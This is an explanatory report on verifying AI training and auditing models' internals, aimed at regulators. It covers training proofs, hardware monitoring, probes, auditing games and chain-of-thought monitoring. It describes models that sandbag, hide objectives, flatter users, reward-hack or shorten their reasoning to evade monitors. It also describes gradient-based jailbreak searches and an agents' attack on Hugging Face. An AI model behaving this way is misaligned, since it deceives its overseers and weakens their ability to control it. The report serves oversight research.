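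The two won't match exactly, because of the same rounding differences that affect recomputed replies. The auditor therefore calculates the error relative to how far the weights moved:

error = distance between the rerun and the reported checkpoint / average distance moved in the segment

If the weights moved 10 units and the two end points are 0.3 apart, the error is 3%. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a limit based on honest reruns.

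Other researchers soon found ways to fake these records. It is easy to invent a history that ends at the right weights if the developer can choose the starting point or construct the data to fit. Choi and colleagues designed a stricter version, called proof-of-training-data, to prevent this:

1. Before training, the developer computes a short code from every item of data and combines the codes into a random seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in one document would change both.
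2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. The auditor receives the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints, recalculates the seed, and confirms that the developer used the right starting weights and order.
4. For every segment, the auditor tests whether the checkpoint at the end has memorised a small sample of the data that the developer says it has just read.
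5. The auditor reruns any segments that look suspicious, and some others at random.

The fourth step relies on an effect that Choi and colleagues discovered. A model predicts text it has just been trained on slightly better than comparable text it hasn't, and this advantage fades as training continues. If checkpoint 8 shows no such advantage on the data listed for segment 8, the developer probably didn't train on that data during that segment. When the auditor samples 1% of the data, the new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting reruns. In the example above, they would occupy the same 10,000 chips for a little over a day.

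Choi and colleagues tried this mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, by simulating several kinds of dishonest developer. The memorisation test detected invented checkpoints and data that the developer claimed to have used but had left out. It couldn't detect undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. When the team secretly added computer code to one segment, amounting to 5% of the data, the weights moved further than usual, and a rerun confirmed that something was wrong. But neither check would detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so the method can't show that a developer never used a particular book, or that nobody planted a hidden trigger in the model.

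Random reruns are also likely to miss undeclared data used in only a small part of the training. Suppose an auditor divides the training into 1,000 segments and reruns 29 at random. If the developer used undeclared data in 100 segments, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. If the developer used it in only one, the chance falls to 2.9%. The 29 reruns would take the original 10,000 chips about two and a half days, or 500 chips 52 days.

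The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning. The model writes much of its own training data during training, so the developer can't set the data and its order in advance. This gap is important because reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers shape a model's behaviour.

The auditor would also see the developer's most valuable secrets, and would need hardware that can reproduce the training. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the audit on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust.

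Newer methods reduce the storage needed for training records. For a model with 400 billion weights, a checkpoint complete enough to resume training takes up roughly 5 terabytes, so a thousand take up about 5 petabytes. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer commits to its checkpoints after each pass through the data. The auditor then selects segments using a random number generated after the commitment, such as the code of the next block in a blockchain. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the rest. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so their developers would have to commit more than once per pass. *OVIG* (2026) is similar, but the developer commits after training, and a committee replays randomly chosen intervals using a data schedule fixed in advance.

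*Verde* (2025) covers disputes between two parties that claim to have run the same training but report different results. A referee finds the first checkpoint at which they disagree, has both rerun only the segment leading up to it with more frequent checkpoints, and repeats this until a single step is in dispute. With 100 checkpoints per round, each party repeats less than 1.1% of the training to settle the dispute and stores a few terabytes. But the method requires a second party to have already run the whole training, which is unlikely for a model that cost tens of millions of euros or more.

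### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that it trained a model on certain data without revealing the data or the weights. The obstacle is again the computing time. Xia and colleagues report that one system takes two to four minutes to prove a single fine-tuning step on a model with 3 billion to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model. At the same ratio, proving 90 days of training would take about 250 years on the same hardware. Another system takes only 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips, but its makers don't report the size of the model.

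*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proving how well the finished model scores on a test. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test sequences, so it can't adjust the weights to suit them. For a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token text, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. But the proof shows only what the training achieved, so a developer that used stolen data could pass as easily as an honest one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports advances in proving which model wrote a reply, but such proofs wouldn't reveal the use of stolen data either.

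### Records from chips and cables

A regulator would depend less on the developer if the hardware kept its own records. Ansari describes a proposal for chips to periodically save short codes computed from the weights in their memory, so that inspectors could later compare the codes from a sample of chips with the developer's account of training. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but the company designed the counters for finding faults, and someone with control of the chip's basic software might be able to alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

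Sensors outside the chip could be ready sooner. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a measuring coil around a chip's power supply and recorded 23 hours of idling, training and answering prompts. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work and used it to flag anything else. The method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds. When Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways, the method still flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals containing it.

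The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, although inspectors could ignore alarms unless they occurred on many chips at once. A more serious problem is that the monitor has to learn from a recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and miss it later.

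Other devices could monitor network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a secure box that would sit on the link between a data centre and the outside world and keep evidence of the traffic for later checks.

Such records could support what researchers call compute accounting. The developer lists what every chip did, inspectors verify samples, and the developer shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want AI companies to log all their computing in this way so that outsiders can verify a slowdown. They argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat.

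For a large developer, 6% could still be a lot. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If 6% of them were wrongly labelled, that would be about 53 million chip-hours, enough to hide two runs the size of the 90-day run on 10,000 chips, which used about 22 million.

### Working out the training data from outside

Outsiders who can't see any records may still learn something about the training data from passages that the model reproduces word for word. But models reproduce only a small part of that data, so researchers have developed membership tests, which check for fainter signs that a particular text was included.

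The usual sign that a model was trained on a text is that it predicts the text unusually well. An outsider needs at least grey-box access to measure this, and the evidence is often weak. A model also predicts clichés and standard legal clauses well without having been trained on the document in question, and Choi and colleagues found that its memory of a text fades as training continues. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tried several tests on models whose training data is public and found that in most cases they did barely better than guessing.

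Suppose a test flags 5% of the texts that a model trained on and 1% of those that it didn't. A newspaper runs the test on 10,000 of its articles. The test will flag about 500 if the developer used all of them and about 100 if it used none. The newspaper could therefore show convincingly that the developer had used much of its archive. It would have more trouble proving that the developer used any particular article. If the developer took one article in ten, the test would correctly flag about 50 and wrongly flag about 90. It would also miss about 950 of the 1,000 articles that the developer used, so a negative result is very weak evidence that an article wasn't used.

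The newspaper also has to know the 1% figure. Measuring it requires articles that were definitely not in the training data but otherwise resemble the ones that might have been. Articles published after the training ended meet the first requirement, but they mention new people and events, so the test may just detect their date.

A publisher that plans ahead can solve this problem. It writes 1,000 random sentences, publishes one, chosen at random, on its website, and keeps the other 999 secret. If the published sentence is more predictable to a later model than all the others, the chance of this happening by coincidence is one in 1,000. The sentence probably has to appear on many pages for the model to memorize it, and the developer may filter out such odd text before training.

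The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Website owners can check whether the summary names their site. Owners of unnamed sites can look for the developer's crawler in their visitor records, but the developer may have visited without training on the text, or trained on a copy found elsewhere. Nobody can tell from a summary alone whether the model was trained on the data it describes. A summary is still useful as a public statement that later evidence, such as a leaked file or a passage the model reproduces, might contradict.

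### Finding out about rewards and incidents

Outsiders can rarely infer from a model's behaviour what its developer rewarded. A chatbot that flatters its users may have learned to do so because the developer rewarded flattery directly, because human raters preferred flattering answers, or because the pre-training text was full of flattery. To find out, an auditor needs the scoring programs, the instructions to raters, and a random sample, drawn from the complete logs, of the model's attempts at training tasks and their scores. If the auditor independently grades 300 of these attempts and finds 40 in which the model cheated and received a high score, the developer rewarded cheating, even if unintentionally.

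Incidents during training are even easier to conceal. A developer who notices that a model has learned to deceive its scoring program can restart from an earlier checkpoint, and the released model will show no sign of the abandoned attempt. Compute accounting might reveal that some chip-hours are missing, but regulators can only find out why from internal messages, logs or staff.

### Verifying international agreements

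Governments that want to limit AI together face a harder version of the same problem, because a country with a secret programme has more money and better security than any company. Much of the research on training records therefore concerns treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that countries describe their declared computing truthfully and checking that they have no undeclared computing.

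*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to proof-of-training-data for declared data centres. Devices in each country's data centres would record commitments to all code and data. The countries would then rerun selected computations in a neutral data centre that they had built and inspected together. This would reveal the results but not either side's secrets. Harack and colleagues think nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

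Estimates of what is ready depend heavily on the method.

| Method | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspecting declared data centres | Possible now (Ansari) |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Possible with little preparation, but of uncertain reliability (Baker and colleagues) |
| Locating chips by the delay in their replies | Near-term (Ansari) |
| Devices attached to network cables | Perhaps a few months to design and install, but with technical problems still to solve (Harack and colleagues; Baker and colleagues) |
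| New meters inside chips | Up to four years of development, then about four more to become widespread (Ansari) |
| Detailed control of AI in weapons | Limited even after five years (Harack and colleagues) |

Checking a chip's location is one cheap method. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. This assumes nobody has extracted the chip's secret key, which would let another machine answer in its place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using such checks first to stop smuggling, which would also test them for use in later treaties.

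*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that most methods need years of research, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still describes the methods as varying in maturity and needing testing. If countries agreed to stop training now, they might have to switch off data centres and send inspectors to check that the centres stay off. Better tools would let the data centres keep running for permitted work.

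One way to simplify the task is to ban training temporarily and allow data centres only to run approved models. Inspectors would then check a sample of the models' answers by recomputing them, and would not have to judge whether a training run stayed within its limits. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) accepts that training is arguably harder to verify, but warns against putting all or most of the effort into the simpler approach. Only training verification would allow some training to continue.

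Undeclared data centres may be the greater weakness. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that outsiders can detect a secret facility with the power of 10,000 H100s, but it relies on a single analysis, which doesn't establish how small a facility they could find. At the 40% utilisation used above, 5,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 58 days.

Some secret AI research may escape detection because it needs so little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of their time. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, an amount Scher considers effectively undetectable. Governments that wanted to restrict such research would have to rely largely on information from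 people. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the US financial regulator does. It pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

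## Examining a model's internal workings

Complete training records wouldn't explain how a model reaches its answers. Even if a bank proved that it had trained a loan model only on lawful data, the model might have learned to infer applicants' ethnicity from their postcodes. To check for this, an auditor can examine the model's weights and activations. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is much easier to read than activations but may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

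### What weights, activations and fine-tuning add

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than access to a model's outputs. A black-box auditor, who has only that access, can't try every prompt or examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot won't explain how to make nerve gas, the auditor doesn't know whether the model refused or a filter blocked its reply. The difference matters because someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filter. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, since language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their decisions. When the auditor does find a fault, they can show the developer the bad replies but not what caused them.

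With the weights, an auditor can search for failures more systematically. A computer can calculate how a small change to each part of the prompt would affect the output. The auditor can use these values, called gradients, to choose which word-pieces to change to get past a safeguard. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so human testers would be unlikely to think of them. Outsiders can get some of this benefit without the weights of the model they are testing. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searching for prompts on a model with published weights and then trying them on those two models, whose weights are secret. But even if such prompts fail, a search using the tested model's own weights might find one that works.

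An auditor can alter a model's activations while it is running. This can directly trigger some harmful internal states that are hard to reach with a prompt. If no modest change to the activations makes the model write malware, that is better evidence that its safeguard works than a list of failed prompts. Casper and colleagues describe this method as an active area of research rather than an established test.

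The third use of white-box access is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but training on a small number of new examples can bring those abilities back. An auditor who fine-tunes the model can find out what someone who stole it, or a customer allowed to fine-tune it, could do with it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well auditors can detect models that conceal their abilities (sandbagging). One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify those two. The second team spent 160 person-hours using prompts, transcripts and the models' activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It classified two correctly when allowed to train the models. Training on a single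 correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors couldn't treat a higher score as proof of sandbagging.

This confusion would matter less to many regulators than it did in the game. A regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know what the model can do, so the score after fine-tuning is relevant whether or not the model was sandbagging. But Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to underperform in this artificial way may be easier to restore than models that came to underperform for other reasons.

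### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to detect a particular property, such as whether a reply is a lie. To build one, an auditor collects replies that people have already labelled as honest or dishonest, runs each through the model, and records the activations at one layer. A layer of a large model might produce 8,000 numbers for each word-piece, which the auditor averages over the whole reply. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each average by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

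score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₈₀₀₀*a*₈₀₀₀ + *b*

Here the *a*s are the averaged activations, and training adjusts the *w*s and *b* until lies tend to score above zero and honest replies below it. The auditor then tries the probe on replies it wasn't trained on. The same method works for other properties, including whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

A high score shows that the activations contain information about lying, but the model may not be using that information. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show this problem in a DeepSeek model that looked for security flaws in code. They trained probes to detect whether its written reasoning contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 AUROC. But classifiers that saw only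 the text did about as well, so the probes might have been picking up what the model had just read.

To test whether the model used the information, the team removed the part of the activations that one probe relied on. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random part. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, but this is the right kind of experiment for a claim about internal workings because it tests cause and effect. An auditor of the loan model would similarly want to remove whatever represents ethnicity and see whether any decisions change.

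Casper and colleagues hope that probes can also provide reassurance. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. If no probe can predict a user's politics from the model's activations, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to them. The reasoning is sound, but auditors will rarely get such a result, because a capable model that reads "I'm a lifelong conservative" will almost certainly represent this fact somewhere, even if it treats everyone the same. A probe can also be too simple to detect information that the model stores in a complicated form.

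### How much deeper access helps

Developers often resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, so regulators need to know when it is worth insisting. Three experiments by Goyal and colleagues, which used probes of different sizes as auditors, show how much the value of this access depends on the task.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, then trained probes to estimate the gap using 4 to 100 queries. For the larger probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while access to the model's hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone. A regulator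 that only wants to compare approval rates should request more queries before requesting the weights.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to be as similar as possible but lead to the opposite decision. An auditor who saw only the decisions did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50), regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. A bare "yes" could be a genuine answer to either input. Access to the model's raw numerical score raised the AUROC by an average of 0.08 across all amounts of data and probe sizes. The last hidden layer added 0.06, the first 0.05 and the middle one almost nothing. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers discard. An auditor without this access would need another way to catch the developer, such as check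 questions with known answers.

The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models with published weights and between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether statements were true or false, and hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

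| What the probe could see | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply without hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Reply plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer were slightly more useful than 3,000 without. Nearly all of the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. But results varied widely between models. A probe given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, more transcripts could also make up for the missing hidden layers. A rule based on how much access an auditor needed for one model might therefore be too strict or too lenient for another.

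The results were much worse for unfamiliar kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, models changed their usual answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. The probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral there, no better than guessing. Training on more examples of the original kind of lie often slightly lowered scores on new kinds.

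### What small classifiers and instructed lies can show

The fairness result should hold for much larger models that make yes-or-no decisions, because it follows from the definition of a fairness gap. The result doesn't address whether a model uses ethnicity in its reasoning.

The result on altered answers is less certain to carry over to the largest commercial models. The classifiers in that experiment took only five numbers as input and had three small hidden layers, so the first layer could easily preserve most of the input. The dishonest developer handed over real activations, but for the wrong input. A more careful developer might forge the activations, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that detecting this would take a sophisticated probe and consistency checks over many samples.

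The lie-detection experiment used more realistic models, but its lies were less realistic. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a recent instruction to deceive may leave traces in a model's activations, and that the probe may have learned to detect those traces instead of lying in general. This explanation fits their finding that, on Llama, performance fell least for a kind of lie that could also involve an instruction to deceive. A coding agent that falsely tells a user it tested a program has not been instructed to lie. The score of 0.67 is therefore probably a better guide than 0.99 to how such a probe would perform in real use, although the lies used to obtain it were also staged.

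Even a good probe can be hard to use when lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90% of the lies while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest replies. In a million replies, it would flag 900 lies and about 50,000 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of the flagged replies would be lies. A probe with an AUROC of 0.67 and the same false alarm rate would catch only about 15% of the lies. Investigators can use a probe to decide where to look, but a regulator couldn't fine a company on the probe's score alone.

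### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor usually doesn't know in advance what is wrong with a model, and so can't train a probe to detect it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested a more open-ended search in an experiment they called an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to discover it, and three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues summarise the difference as one of access, since the successful teams had the weights and training data while the fourth had only an API.

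The game is good evidence that more access can help, but it involved only four teams and one model. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later experiment in which AI agents played the same game repeatedly. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings did so 42% of the time. To win, the agents needed both interpretability tools, which help people understand a model's internal computations, and a search of the training data. In one example, an agent using the tools came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

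Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 56 models in *AuditBench* and found less encouraging results for interpretability. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The team had trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model with different tools and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

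The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI model write many varied openings for texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. Interpretability tools improved results with some models and worsened them with others. One tool altered activations to make the model more honest, but the success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have.

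One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed it, and no interpretability tool helped. But when another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Sheshadri and colleagues class this as a black-box tool because it doesn't use activations, but an ordinary ChatGPT account doesn't offer it, so a regulator might still have to ask for special access.

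Success also depended heavily on how the team had created the behaviour. The auditor found the behaviour about half the time when the model had learned it from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. When the model had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, the average fell to 22.2%, and no tool worked much better than ordinary conversation. Nobody knows which of these models is most like one that developed an unwanted behaviour by accident.

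An interpretability tool can also appear to help in such comparisons when a few better questions would have revealed the same thing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by varying how honestly a model explained itself. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions according to secret rules, each based on one to four of ten listed facts. In one scenario, the rule might be to break a safety policy only if logging was off, oversight was low and the estimated risk was above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

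The auditor was right about 75% of the time from the ten decisions alone. When models explained themselves truthfully, reading the explanation raised this to 82%, which was better than any interpretability tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools based on gradients improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The other tools, including sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into features that people can label), gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that most of these tools mainly showed which facts were in the prompt, whereas gradients showed which facts affected the decision.

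The gradient result is therefore more useful to a regulator than a gain of 3 to 5 points suggests. Predicting a decision requires knowing the exact thresholds in the rule, but a regulator investigating discrimination may only need to know whether the rule uses ethnicity. The best gradient tool helped much more with this narrower task, raising the auditor's score for naming the right facts from 62 to 78 out of 100 when models gave no explanation. However, the conditions were favourable because the models had only 2 billion weights and their prompts listed every relevant fact by name. A real loan model might infer ethnicity from a combination of postcode, surname and shopping habits.

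In all of these experiments, researchers had deliberately put the behaviours into the model. This lets them check whether the auditor was right, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that tools which help with implanted behaviours may not help with ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues think that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which would make real problems harder to find than implanted ones. But real problems could also be easier to find, because a model with an accidental fault hasn't usually been trained to conceal it.

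### Written reasoning as evidence

Leading language models often write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor can search this text for signs of misconduct that the final answer may not reveal, such as a plan to deceive the program that scores the model's work. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI believes that monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have exposed their attack on Hugging Face, but the monitoring system wasn't running at the time.

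A chain of thought is useful evidence only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways it can be unfaithful and tests that researchers use for each.

| How the reasoning can mislead | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Add a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint |
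| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove part of the reasoning, and see whether performance falls as expected |
| The model encodes information in its choice or order of words | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and see whether performance falls |

Suppose a model answers a medical question correctly, but switches to a different answer when the prompt says a professor prefers it. If the model's reasoning covers only the symptoms, it leaves out what changed the answer. An outsider can run this test without access to the model's weights, but needs to see the reasoning. Passing shows only that the reasoning included this particular hint. No single test covers all three problems, so Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the results of several.

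A model's reasoning can also be accurate but of little use to whoever checks it. Li and colleagues asked three AI judges to rate the DeepSeek model's analyses in their security test as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The judges were given the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer. Their ratings matched the human ratings 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, all three judges accepted a technical-sounding explanation of a memory error that couldn't happen. Across three models, they labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two people working from the same material agreed moderately well, so the problem was at least partly with the judges.

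In a second study, Li and colleagues used hints from a supposed authority to change models' answers to factual questions. A monitor that read the reasoning correctly identified which answers had changed. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the experiment didn't show that the reasoning helped. A regulator assessing a monitor should ask for this comparison. If the monitor catches 80% of misconduct when it reads the reasoning and 78% when it sees only the agent's actions, reading the reasoning adds little.

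This form of evidence is also becoming less reliable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a substantial drop in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning. Astra can complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports, citing OpenAI's documentation, that in one test the model shortened its reasoning disproportionately just from being told about a monitor.

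Still, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gives reasons not to dismiss written reasoning yet. The company found no evidence that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and most of the evasion it observed came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that require less reasoning. Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained readable. Davies and Bearman also warn that developers can make the problem worse by penalising suspicious passages during training, because the model may learn to omit its intentions while behaving just as badly.

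Anyone can run an open model such as DeepSeek's and read its raw reasoning. Users of the leading commercial chatbots generally get a summary, which Li and colleagues say may remove hesitation and changes of mind or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. For example, if the raw text reads "The test fails, but the user may not check, so report success" and the summary reads "Reviewed the test results and prepared a report", an outsider would miss both the failed test and the plan to report success anyway.

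Developers have some good reasons for withholding the raw text. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore propose giving it only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, along with relevant details of the model's design. Those details matter because a model that does more of its reasoning internally might still write a plausible chain of thought. Davies and Bearman also checked which of their five proposed indicators OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind report. Every indicator had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. Most of the figures come from the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't repeat without the raw reasoning.

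### When a developer hides a behaviour deliberately

In theory, a developer can hide some behaviours in a model so well that finding them is infeasible even with the full weights. A regulator therefore can't treat a clean inspection as proof that a model contains no hidden behaviour. But this limit applies to developers who set out to deceive and have the cryptographic expertise to do it, not to behaviour that nobody tried to hide, such as a model learning to flatter its users because human raters liked flattery.

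Ordinary difficulties are likely to stop auditors before the theoretical limit does. The auditors in the sandbagging game misclassified most of the models even though nothing they were looking for was impossible to find, and many of the behaviours in *AuditBench* went undiscovered although the team had used standard training methods. Better tools and more time could improve those results but wouldn't overcome the theoretical limit. White-box access is still worth having for a regulator worried about careless companies. The limit is much more serious for a government worried that a hostile state has planted a secret trigger in a model it plans to use in its army, and that government would need evidence about who trained the model and how.

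A hidden behaviour can be easier to find when there is a second model for comparison. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained two nearly identical neural networks, only one of which had learned a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team tried to identify it. The second team could compare the two networks instead of searching one on its own. Regulators won't normally have a matching copy of a commercial model without the behaviour, but they could ask for versions saved earlier in training. These would be much more useful if the behaviour appeared late in training than if it was there from the start.

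### Can interpretability support regulation?

Casper and colleagues think interpretability could eventually give regulators evidence that behavioural tests can't. If auditors understood how a model makes a certain kind of decision, they could predict its behaviour on whole classes of untested input. They could also check whether a company's explanation of a decision is true, which matters where the law gives people a right to an explanation. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far thoroughly explained only how models do simple tasks, and that doing the same for large models is an unsolved problem.

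*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes reducing the work with a shared catalogue of features, which experts would interpret once and auditors would reuse for each new model. An auditor could then see whether a feature that looks unusual is common to many models or unique to the one under investigation. The team tried this on five open models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights, planting objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. A regulator with a small staff would benefit greatly from such a catalogue if it worked for leading models, but the developers of those models would have to let auditors record the activations.

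Doubters can point to two benchmarks. The best tools in *AuditBench* didn't use the model's internals, and most of the interpretability tools in *Pando* gave no reliable benefit, even with small models and simple rules. An AI research agent then ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours to try to improve on the best method in *Pando*, but found only modest gains. These results give some support to a claim Google made in 2021, while lobbying the EU over the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, and Google had an obvious interest in making it.

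The benchmarks are a reason not to rely on today's interpretability tools, but they are not a reason to deny auditors access to the weights. Auditors also need that access for gradient-based searches and for fine-tuning, which recovered abilities that prompts had missed. The two sides disagree partly because they have different uses in mind. An unreliable tool can still help an investigator if it produces a lead that further tests can confirm, as with the model that recommended bottled water. But current tools miss too much to certify that a model has no hidden objective, because the regulator would have to trust the tool when it finds nothing.

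A regulator could reasonably demand access to a model's weights without prescribing an interpretability method. If a rule required every developer to submit a sparse-autoencoder report, developers could comply even if their reports revealed nothing useful. An auditor with access to the weights could choose the method that suits the claim being checked, and switch when researchers develop a better one.

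## What outside evaluators see when companies let them in

Outsiders usually need the developer's permission to examine a leading model's weights, training records or raw reasoning. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to grant this permission more often by letting a few outside groups send embedded evaluators, who work inside a company temporarily with some of the access employees have. These evaluators see far more than the public does, but the company largely decides what they see and how much they can publish. The best-documented case is an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

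### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July to investigate the attack. Two of its staff did the work with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

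The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the cybersecurity benchmark the agents were working on had contributed to their behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

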